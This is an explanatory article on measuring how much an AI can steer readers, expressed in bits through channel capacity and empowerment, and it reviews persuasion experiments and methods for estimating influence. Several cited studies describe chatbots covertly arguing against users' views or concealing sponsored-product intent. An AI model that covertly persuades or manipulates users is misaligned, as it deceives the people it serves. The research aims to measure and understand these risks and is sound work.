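# Modeling human readers to estimate how much an AI can steer the world through text

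## What it means to measure an AI's influence through its readers

An AI system's influence through text is the difference its choice of words makes to what its readers later believe or do. A chatbot that recommends a product has some influence, and so does a program that decides which facts to put first in a summary, although both affect the world only through people. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, offers a way to measure this influence in bits. The AI's choice of message is the input, the reader is a noisy channel, and the reader's later behavior is the output.

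To measure an AI's influence, an analyst needs a *human response model*, which assigns a probability to each outcome given the message, the reader and the reader's history. Real models can be very large, but the smallest has only two rows and two columns and still illustrates most of the ideas.

### A two-by-two table

Suppose an AI recommends one of two restaurants, A or B, to a reader who then eats at one of them. The response model could look like this:

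| | Reader chooses A | Reader chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| AI recommends B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Whichever restaurant the AI recommends, the reader goes there 70% of the time.

A *bit* is the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits for any set of probabilities: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over the possible values y of the outcome Y. A 50/50 outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 outcome has 0.881 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

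If the AI recommends A and B equally often, an observer who has not seen the recommendation can only give 50/50 odds on where the reader will eat, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer who has seen it can give 70/30 odds, which leaves 0.881 bits. The difference, 0.119 bits, is the *mutual information* between recommendation and choice, or how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where X is the message, Y is the outcome, and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the message.

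Mutual information depends on how often the AI sends each message. If it recommended A nine times out of ten, the same table would give only 0.044 bit, because the messages would vary less. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any mix of messages can produce, so it doesn't depend on how often the AI actually sends each one. For a symmetric table like this one, an even split produces the maximum, so the capacity is 0.119 bit.

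*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) assigns 0 bits to an agent whose actions have no effect, and log₂ N bits to an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states. With two restaurants, the maximum is 1 bit. If a reader follows the AI's advice 70% of the time, the capacity is only about an eighth of a bit.

### Empowerment, and where the human belongs

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single measure of control that would make sense for a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a person with a bank account. They proposed the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register, and called it *empowerment*.

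In Klyubin and colleagues' version of empowerment, only effects that the agent can perceive count. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. This restriction doesn't suit a measure of a chatbot's influence. A chatbot rarely finds out where the reader ate, but anyone worried about its influence will want to count its effect on that choice. The mathematics doesn't require the restriction, since Klyubin and colleagues noted that any function of the variables downstream of the action can replace the sensor reading. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) makes a similar change for AI agents that play text games and use websites. It defines empowerment over the underlying state of the environment instead of the agent's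 observations of it. Here, too, empowerment means the capacity from an agent's actions to later states of its world, whether or not the agent sees them.

An even more similar measure comes from video games. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) programmed computer-controlled opponents using *transfer empowerment*, the potential influence of one agent's actions on what another agent later senses. The quantity in the restaurant example is the same, with a text-producing AI in place of the opponent and a reader's choice in place of what the player senses.

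Any empowerment calculation needs transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the current state and the action. When a robot pushes a block, these probabilities come from physics. But most of the process between an AI's recommendation and its outcome takes place inside a person, so the probabilities depend mainly on that person. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment and the Three Laws*, likewise treat a robot's human companion as part of the "rest of the system" through which the robot's actions have their effects.

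Salge and Polani also showed how much empowerment estimates depend on the assumptions about the human. In one simulation, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it came too close to a person. They mapped the robot's empowerment twice, changing only the assumed pattern of the person's next three steps. The zone where the robot lost all control moved, and the more accurate model of the person gave a sharper map because it added less noise to the robot's predictions. They saw a similar effect with a companion character in a dungeon game. Its model treated every player action as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the character kept out of the player's line of fire. When the programmers changed the model to assume a benevolent player, the character became less inclined to flee, even though the players themselves had not changed. Likewise, the figure of 0.119 bit describes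 real diners only as well as the restaurant table does.

### Sending a message and observing one

Each row of the table must give what would happen if the AI sent that message. Logs of past behavior show what readers did when the AI happened to send it, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose readers ignore an AI's restaurant recommendations. Half of them want restaurant A and half want B. The AI guesses each reader's preference from past orders, gets it right 80% of the time, and recommends the restaurant it expects the reader to choose. In the logs, 80% of the readers who saw a recommendation for A went to A, and a table built from those logs has a capacity of 0.278 bit. The true capacity is zero, because every reader would have made the same choice after the opposite recommendation. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) constructs an extreme version called the schedule trap,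 in which an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. A model that mistakes the schedule for the agent's own action yields 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model yields 0.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the distinction. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among cases where someone observes message x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone intervenes and sends x. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, state that empowerment needs the second kind. Observed frequencies are enough only if the analyst can rule out both a common cause of message and outcome and any influence of the outcome on the message. Mutual information alone can't show whether a recommendation caused a choice, because it is symmetric, so each carries the same amount of information about the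 other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) describes a fix by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, which uses interventional probabilities in the formula for mutual information. This removes correlations created by anything upstream of the message, such as a reader's existing taste in food. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a similar quantity that is not symmetric. To calculate capacity, the analyst then chooses the message frequencies that make the result as large as possible.

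Advertising shows how wide the gap can be. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) examined 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook, where the delivery system picks ads for users partly by predicting who will respond. The researchers measured the true effects from the experiments, then set the control groups aside and tried to recover those effects by comparing users who had seen the ad with users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. For purchases, the median *lift* (the percentage by which the ad raised the outcome) was 5% in the experiments and 24% with the better of the two statistical methods. For page views, the figures were 29% and 83%. Gordon and colleagues attribute the discrepancy more to the data than to the methods, since the platform does not keep the details of the auctions that decided which users saw which ads. A chatbot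 that fits its messages to each reader creates much the same problem for anyone who later studies its logs.

Conversations raise a further difficulty, because the reader's replies shape what the AI writes next. *Directed Information* (2026) shows that the mutual information between the AI's messages and the reader's replies is the sum of two parts, one flowing from messages to replies and the other from earlier replies back to messages. On average, the gap between observing the messages and setting them is exactly the second part. A program that repeated the reader's last remark could therefore have high mutual information with the reader's replies without influencing them.

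### Four choices to fix first

An estimate of an AI's influence in bits means little until the analyst has specified the messages the AI can choose from, the outcome, the time span, and what the AI knows about the reader.

The *message set* is the collection of texts that the AI is assumed able and allowed to send. With one message the capacity is zero, however much the reader's behavior varies, and with N messages it cannot exceed log₂ N bits. Adding a message never lowers capacity, since the AI can always leave it unsent. A paraphrase that affects readers in the same way as the original adds nothing, however, and Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating actions with identical effects as a single action. Limits on what the AI may do belong here as well: Tsiokos counts only those sequences of actions that fit within a budget. (Once there are more than a few messages, finding the best mix takes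 an algorithm.)

The *outcome* is the later fact whose dependence on the message is being measured. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a book's page with the left or right hand. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) builds this choice into the definition, with a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state that matter. A careless choice of outcome can dominate the measurement. An AI that asks people to type back one of 512 code words gets 9 bits from anyone who reliably complies, whereas its effect on a yes-or-no vote can never exceed 1 bit.

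The *time span* covers how many messages the AI sends and how long afterward the analyst checks the outcome. If each message recommends one of two restaurants, there are 2ⁿ possible series of n messages, and a series can have effects that no single message has. Tsiokos compared two versions of a small simulated world, one in which the order of moves mattered and one in which it made little difference. Both gave a median of 1.05 bits over one step, but over two steps the order-sensitive version reached 1.66 bits and the other 1.12. Persuasion may well have order effects, for instance if a question makes the reader more receptive to a later pitch. It also matters whether the AI fixes the series in advance or adapts it to the replies. Salge and colleagues cite an example in which such feedback raises empowerment.

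Finally, capacity depends on *what the AI knows about the reader*. Suppose half of all diners follow a recommendation 70% of the time, while the other half are contrarians who follow it only 30% of the time. If the AI cannot tell them apart, the average reader picks each restaurant half the time whatever it recommends, so its capacity is zero. If it can tell them apart, its capacity is 0.119 bits with each group, because it can recommend A to a contrarian in order to fill restaurant B. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average capacity with partial knowledge of the situation is at least as high as with no knowledge, and at most as high as with full knowledge. Access to readers' profiles can therefore increase an AI's capacity even if the readers and the messages it can send stay the same.

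With all four specified, the opening example can be stated in full. The AI has 0.119 bit of influence over where a reader eats tonight when it makes a single choice between two recommendations and knows nothing about the individual reader.

### From effect sizes to bits

Experiments on persuasion usually report their results in percentage points, so a conversion is useful. Take two messages that the AI sends equally often. After one of them the outcome has probability p + D/2, and after the other p − D/2, so that p is the average and D is the difference between the two. Write h(x) for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x, that is, h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂(1−x). The mutual information is then exactly

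I = h(p) − ½ [h(p + D/2) + h(p − D/2)].

Plotted against x, the function h is a dome. Its height at the midpoint p is greater than the average of its heights at two points on either side, and the information is the gap between them. When D is small, the gap depends only on how sharply the dome curves at p, which the second derivative gives: h″(p) = −1/(p(1−p) ln 2). Expanding h around p, the terms proportional to D cancel, because one message moves the probability up by as much as the other moves it down. The next terms do not cancel. Each equals h″(p) D²/8, and subtracting their average leaves

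I ≈ D² / (8 p(1−p) ln 2) bits.

For the restaurants, p is 0.5 and D is 0.4, which gives 0.115 bit against the exact 0.119. The approximation is good for most effects that experiments find and poor only for very large ones:

| Chance of choosing A after each message | D | Approximate bits | Exact bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% or 49.5% | 0.01 | 0.000072 | 0.000072 |
| 55% or 45% | 0.10 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
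| 60% or 40% | 0.20 | 0.0289 | 0.0290 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.40 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 100% or 0% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The number of bits depends on the square of D, so doubling a small effect roughly quadruples the bits. An effect of one percentage point around an even split comes to 0.000072 bit per reader. At that rate, one bit would require about 14,000 readers, each responding independently to a separately chosen message. Squaring also magnifies measurement errors. If a study overstated an effect on purchases by the ratio of the two medians in Gordon and colleagues, 24 to 5, the estimated bits would be about 23 times the correct number.

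The number of bits also depends on the average p. A difference of 0.2 percentage points around a base rate of 1% carries about as many bits as a difference of one point around 50%. The measured influence on rare outcomes, such as donations or purchases, can therefore be larger than their small percentages suggest.

When the effect is small, sending the two messages equally often is close to the best the AI can do, because the information is proportional to q(1−q), where q is the frequency of one message, and this peaks at one half. The formula therefore also estimates capacity, as long as D is the difference between two messages the AI could send. Many trials compare a persuasive text with no text, and "no text" then counts as one of the two messages. An AI that could raise the share choosing A from 50% to 70%, but could not push it below 50%, would have about 0.030 bit, a quarter of what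 it would have if it could steer readers equally far in either direction.

### What a capacity leaves out

A capacity describes what the AI could do with its messages, whether or not it does it. Salge and Polani illustrate this with an agent that values having the option to jump off a cliff but never jumps. Suppose the restaurant AI recommends A to everyone, every day. Compared with an even split, it moves a fifth of all diners to A. The capacity is still 0.119 bit, but the mutual information between the AI's messages and the diners' choices is zero because the messages never vary. A measure of this realized information would therefore miss the steering. Song and colleagues do measure realized information, which they call effective empowerment, but they use it as a proxy for how capable an agent is. Its advantage is that they can estimate it from records of the agent's behavior.

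The formula does not include the AI's intentions either. If diners went to B 70% of the time when the AI recommended A, and to A 70% of the time when it recommended B, the capacity would still be 0.119 bit, even though an AI trying to fill restaurant A by recommending it would usually fail. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general result of this kind about people who pursue goals with a robot's help. In the paper's example, two interfaces both let an observer learn 0.9 bit about which goal a person is pursuing, but the person reaches the goal 90% of the time with one interface and never with the other, which swaps the results.

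A capacity also doesn't show whether the influence matters or does any good. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can either give a person control of a board of switches that don't affect anything the person wants, or help the person reach any of four goals. The person's capacity is 9 bits with the switches and 3.7 bits with the help, so a robot that maximized it would choose the switches. Similarly, an AI's capacity over its readers can be the same whether they are booking vaccination appointments or sending payments to a fraudster, because the tables for the two cases can contain identical probabilities.

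## Collecting human responses with randomized trials and panel data

The probabilities in the restaurant table were made up. An analyst studying a real AI has to estimate real ones from people's responses, and the most reliable way is to randomly assign which message each person gets.

### Randomizing the message

To compare two messages, A and B, on a yes-or-no outcome, the researcher tosses a coin for each reader to decide which message to send, then counts the answers. The share of A's readers who say yes estimates P(Y = yes | do(X = A)), and the share of B's readers who say yes estimates P(Y = yes | do(X = B)). Because the coin toss is independent of what readers already want, an AI gets no credit for merely guessing their preferences.

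Detecting small effects takes many readers. When a trial compares two messages with n readers each and an outcome rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.5/n). With 1,000 readers per message, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point, which is barely enough to detect a one-point effect, takes 20,000 readers per message.

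Asking for each reader's opinion both before and after the message makes a trial much more precise. If the two ratings correlate at r, adjusting for the first removes a share r² of the variance in the second. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with chatbots, reports a correlation of 0.94 in its control group. With that correlation, the adjustment removes 88% of the variance, so a trial needs less than an eighth as many people for the same precision.

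Ratings can change between the two surveys for reasons other than the message. People may answer differently the second time because the first question made them think, or because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to find. A control group answers the same questions before and after a neutral conversation, which lets the researcher subtract such changes. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which measures how ordinary chatbots affect views on policy, restricted its control chatbot to talking about travel. Otherwise, participants who had just answered policy questions might have discussed those issues with the chatbot, as the treatment group did. In *The AI's Poker Face*, even a non-directive conversation moved opinion by 0.37 points relative to control, on a scale from −5 to 5, so such a conversation belongs in the response table as a third message.

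Many researchers also randomize which side the AI argues. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies that did this to avoid shifting opinion overall. The design also helps with estimating capacity, because it measures responses to arguments on both sides. In *The AI's Poker Face*, an AI arguing one way moved opinion by 0.96 points relative to control, and an AI arguing the other way moved it by 0.38, which put the two groups about 1.3 points apart. Because the number of bits grows with the square of the gap, using the two opposed arguments conveys about twice as many bits as using the stronger argument and the control.

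### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) combined these elements in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text chat with an AI persuader or a human one, or to a control chat with ChatGPT-4o on a non-political subject. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Chats with a persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes, after which participants rated the position again. The analysis compared the later ratings, adjusting for the earlier rating, the issue and the participant's number of previous chats.

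| Persuader | Shift relative to control (points) | Unrestricted AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old chats. Their results improved by 1.0 point after coaching, but this could be due to chance.

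Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's lead over coached debaters by holding it to the debaters' pace. Unrestricted, the AI sent 294 words per message in under a second and led by 4.1 points. At about 55 words every 92 seconds, its lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Length and speed are therefore part of the message set in a capacity estimate. An analyst who assumes short, slow messages will estimate less influence than one who allows 300-word replies, even with the same model and readers. The slowed AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per chat instead of 37, and across 13 conditions the number of claims correlated closely with the persuasive effect. Because the limit changed length, delay and the number of claims together, we can't tell which mattered most.

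These points are positions on a rating scale, so they can't go straight into the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. A close relative of that formula works. The term p(1−p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and replacing it with the variance of the ratings gives

I ≈ d² / (8 ln 2) bits,

where d is the difference between the two messages in standard deviations. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a 13-point shift would be 0.52 standard deviations, or about 0.049 bit. An observer who also knew each reader's earlier rating would face less leftover variation, and the same shift would carry more bits.

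Estimates of persuasion also depend on the model and the outcome measured. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Beliefs and actions can also respond differently. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and found that it could substantially raise or lower belief. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the arguments against a theory had a large effect and the arguments for it had little. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures both attitudes and behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects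 on the two can be uncorrelated, and that the dense information that changes attitudes does less to produce political action.

Their fourth experiment measured an action directly by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence relative to the control chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Such a small donation is still a low-stakes decision, so inferring voting behavior from it would be risky.

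### Following the same people over time

A single before-and-after trial gives one row per message. *Panel data*, which are repeated measurements of the same people, give *transitions*, the probabilities P(s′ | s, x) that a reader in state s who gets message x is in state s′ at the next measurement. The state could be the reader's current opinion or a fuller record of what the reader believes and has already heard.

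Surveying different people each time can't measure these probabilities. If half the public supports a policy in both May and June, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or a fifth of supporters and a fifth of opponents switched sides. Only repeated interviews with the same people can distinguish these cases, and an AI would have very different opportunities in each. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues report that among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with various kinds of human persuaders.

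The AI's lead over human persuaders varied with people's initial opinions. It was 8.7 points among people with fairly unfavorable opinions (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly favorable ones (the 75th), who also had less room to move. But information about a reader doesn't always help an AI persuade. Simon's article *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) describes a trial with more than 42,000 British participants in which tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

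Panels also show how long an effect lasts. Suppose that in a month without messages a share a of supporters become opponents, and a share b of opponents become supporters. If p is the share of supporters now, next month's share is

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p.

Two groups that differ by D this month will therefore differ by (1 − a − b)D next month. If a and b are both 0.1, the difference shrinks by 20% each month, and the bits, which depend on its square, shrink by 36%.

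Real opinions don't decay at such a steady rate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. At that pace, almost nothing would be left after ten months. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about a seventh remained. The two studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest a fast early drop followed by a slow one. To reproduce that, a model with only two states, support and oppose, would also need to represent something like how firmly a person holds the opinion. If the spread of ratings stays the same, a seventh of the effect carries only about a fiftieth of the bits. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

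The control group has to take part in the follow-up too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an index of movement in the chatbot's intended direction. In the treatment condition, the index averaged 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. In the control condition, it rose from −0.020 to 0.030. Net of control, the effect grew from 0.107 to 0.128 rather than nearly doubling, and with about 50 participants that increase could easily be chance.

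Later messages can undo the effects of earlier ones. Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed the effect of an AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory. To learn transition probabilities for a series of messages, a researcher should randomize again at every step. If only the first message is random and the AI picks the second after reading the reply, readers who get different second messages will already differ before they read them. An analyst can then fit behavioral models to the data to estimate responses to histories that few people in the panel went through.

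### Dropout, noise and chosen topics

People who drop out of a study can bias the comparison that randomization created. Suppose 97 of 100 people in one group finish and half of them say yes, while only 95 of 100 finish in the other. To equalize the shares that remain, *Lee bounds* remove two people from the first group and calculate its result twice, once without two who said yes and once without two who said no. The first group's result could then lie anywhere from 48.9% to 51.1%. That range is wide enough to hide an effect of one percentage point, but it would matter much less for an effect of 20 points.

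In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after being matched with a partner. The rate differed between conditions in two of the four experiments, but the AI's lead over the human persuaders stayed positive under Lee bounds. Only about two-thirds of the participants in the first three experiments returned for the follow-up. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human, and the AI still led after the researchers accounted for the missing people.

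Noise in the ratings causes a different problem, because it looks like people changing their minds. If opinions follow a bell curve centered on the neutral point, and two ratings correlate at 0.94, as in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, then about 11% of the people who first reported opposition would report support the second time, even if nobody's real opinion had changed. (The figure is arccos(0.94)/π. It would be lower on issues where few people are near the middle.) An analyst who treated these switches as real would conclude that opinions are less stable than they are. The noise also makes the link between message and outcome harder to detect, which can lead the analyst to underestimate an AI's influence.

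With three or more measurements of each person's opinion, an analyst can separate noise from real change. Let ρ be the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real opinion, and let s be the correlation between people's real opinions at one measurement and the next. If past opinions affect future ones only through the current one, adjacent ratings correlate at ρs, and the first and third correlate at ρs². Suppose these correlations are 0.80 and 0.72. Dividing the second by the first gives s = 0.90, and then ρ = 0.89. So 11% of the variation in ratings is noise, and real opinions are more stable than the raw correlation of 0.80 suggests.

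The last difficulty is that users of a real chatbot choose what to talk about. Someone who asks about a tax proposal probably cares more about taxes than someone who asks for recipes, and may be about to change their mind for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Comparing users who discussed the proposal with users who didn't would mix those differences with the chatbot's effect. A researcher can avoid this by randomly assigning each user to one of two versions of the chatbot's instructions, then comparing everyone in the two groups, whatever they asked about.

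### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used that approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

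We can convert these results to bits if we assume, for illustration, that 50% of users would agree with the chatbot's side without persuasion, and that the AI chooses equally often between persuading and not persuading. Covert persuasion raises agreement to 51% and carries about 0.00007 bit per user. The open conversation raises it to 71% and carries about 0.034 bit, more than 400 times as much.

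That ratio is imprecise. A result that rounds to 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and this rounding alone allows ratios from about 200 to 1,900. Using the standard deviations instead gives 0.0002 bit against 0.023, a ratio of about 110. The open conversation carried far more information in all of these calculations, but the experiment doesn't determine the ratio to better than an order of magnitude.

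Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The two results could differ so much for several reasons, which also matter to someone building a response model.

One is *exposure*, or whether and how much a person reads the message. Everyone who had the open conversation encountered its arguments, but users of the covert chatbot encountered them only if they brought up the policy. If a tenth of those users did, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, an average effect of 1 point across all users would mean an average of 10 points among that tenth. Exposure alone could explain the whole gap if only about one user in 21 saw the arguments.

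Another is *overtness*, which may have two opposing effects. An AI that doesn't need to hide its purpose can argue harder. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a chatbot that promoted sponsored products. When participants knew about the promotion and saw "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% chose a promoted product, compared with 40.7% when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent. But a reader who knows the AI's purpose can also be on guard against it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) isolates this second effect. Its chatbot didn't know what each participant had been told about it, so it could not adapt its arguments, and disclosing its persuasive intent reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson also reduced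 persuasion. So if openness helped the AI in the eight-week experiment, it was probably by letting it argue more forcefully.

The number of claims people read may also have differed. A conversation devoted to one policy has room for dozens of claims, while a covert argument has to fit into an answer about something else. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, it made about a third as many claims and its effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. If that relationship carries over, the number of claims would explain a 21-fold difference only if the covert arguments contained very few. Timing could also have contributed, since the open conversation came after a period of ordinary use and its arguments may have been fresher in people's minds.

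An experiment could separate these causes by assigning each one independently. Some participants would have to discuss the policy and others could choose their topics. Within each group, half would know the chatbot's aim. All versions of the chatbot would make the same number of claims.

### Adjusting a capacity for exposure

Most persuasion trials pay people to read the messages, so they measure the response to a message that someone has read. In daily life, many people never read the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits persuasion into a "receive" step and an "accept" step. According to Simon, the paper estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. By that measure, the chatbot's advantage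 is at most about twofold.

The effect of exposure on capacity is simple when the observer can tell who read the message. Let E be 1 if the reader reads it, with probability e, and 0 if the reader ignores it, and assume that this doesn't depend on which message the AI sent. The information that the outcome and E together carry about the message is

I(X; Y, E) = I(X; E) + I(X; Y | E) = 0 + e · I(X; Y | E = 1).

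The first term is zero because whether someone read the message is independent of which message it was. People who ignored it contribute nothing to the second term. Since e multiplies the information for every possible mix of messages, the maximum, which is the capacity, is e times what it would be with full attention. If readers ignore 30% of messages, the capacity falls by 30%.

An observer who can't tell who read the message loses more information. Suppose half of the diners in the restaurant example don't read the recommendation and choose between A and B at random, so that it succeeds 60% of the time across all diners instead of 70%. An observer who knows which diners read it gets half of the original 0.119 bit, or about 0.060. One who sees only the restaurant choices gets 0.029 bit, about a quarter of the original. An analyst therefore needs to say whether the outcome includes a record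 of exposure. The condition that exposure doesn't depend on the message can also fail, for instance if people are more likely to open emails with alarming subject lines. Exposure then carries information about the message too, and the AI can also influence people through the subject line.

Reported exposure can be very low. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli cites one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that sent chatbot messages to voters and got a response from only 1.7%. If each of those conversations were as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment, the capacity per targeted voter would be about 0.0006 bit for an observer who knows who responded, and 0.000009 bit for one who doesn't. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion is having little real-world effect, partly because the party that spent most on AI advertising did worse than its polls predicted.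 But election results are a weak test of the chatbots, because a 21-point effect on 1.7% of voters would move the average by less than 0.4 points, and the polls in that election were off by about four points.

### Every tested action gives a lower bound

No trial can test every text an AI might send, and leaving out an effective message makes the AI look less influential than it is. A trial can still establish a minimum. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, make this idea precise for companies that run digital platforms. They define *performative power* as the most that a firm could change its users' behavior, on average, with any single action available to it:

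P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here F is the set of actions the firm can take, U is the set of users, z(u) describes what user u does now, and z_f(u) describes what the same user would do under action f. Dist measures how far apart the two are, such as the difference in hours of video watched, and "sup" is the largest value that any action achieves or approaches. That value is at least as large as the effect of any tested action, so every valid experiment gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues point out that existing research on display positions can also provide a lower bound, because a platform could always rearrange its recommendations.

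Channel capacity has the same property, because the number of bits measured in a trial of two messages is a minimum for any larger set that contains both. The bound still depends on which actions the analyst counts as available. If a chatbot company can get all its users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation, its performative power over answers to the policy question is at least 0.21, based on the eight-week experiment. If it can only insert arguments when users raise the topic, the minimum is 0.01.

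The average effect of a tested action can also be much smaller than its contribution to performative power. Suppose a recommendation moves 15% of diners toward restaurant A and another 15% away from it. The average effect is zero, but performative power includes all 30% whose behavior changed. An ordinary trial can't detect this on its own, because it doesn't show what the same diner would have done after the other message.

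Hardt and colleagues also separate *learning*, in which a firm predicts what people will do anyway, from *steering*, in which it moves them toward behavior it prefers. The restaurant AI that recommended whatever each diner already wanted was only learning. They prove that a firm's performative power puts an upper limit on how much more it can gain by steering than by prediction alone. In their market model, competition limits steering because users can leave, and when two firms offer perfect substitutes, both may have no performative power.

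### Estimating influence from records alone

Outside researchers often can't run experiments on a platform. They may still get records of what it showed people and what those people did next. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, worked out when such records are enough to estimate what they call the *steerability of consumption*. For two possible platform actions u and u′, it is

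S(u, u′) = E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u′)] − E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u)],

the difference in average consumption x at time t if someone had set the previous action to u′ instead of u.

The standard approach compares people with the same history who happened to get different actions. This requires *overlap*, meaning that every action has some chance of occurring after every history. Recommendation algorithms often violate overlap by giving people with the same history the same recommendation. Finding two people who match also gets harder as histories get longer.

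Cheng and colleagues get around this with a model of how users and platform respond to each other:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}).

Consumption depends on the previous period's consumption, the platform's previous action and an outside shock ξ, such as a news event. The platform's action depends on current consumption and its own previous action. In this model, an analyst only needs to match people on their most recent consumption, and shocks can supply variation that the algorithm doesn't.

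Suppose two people both watch three hours of cryptocurrency videos this week, but one has watched them for a month and the other started after a sudden jump in the price of Bitcoin. The platform recommends more of these videos to the first person, because its earlier recommendations carry over. If the model is right, the average difference in how much people like these two watch next week shows the effect of the recommendations. The comparison needs shocks in two successive periods, an earlier one that varies what the platform recommended in the past and a later one that brings people with different pasts to the same level of consumption. Cheng and colleagues prove that two shocks are enough if the platform responds to changes in consumption in a sufficiently rich way, and that with fewer than two there are always starting conditions under which the effect can't be determined from the records.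 But if all the relationships are linear and the records cover at least two periods, one shock can be enough.

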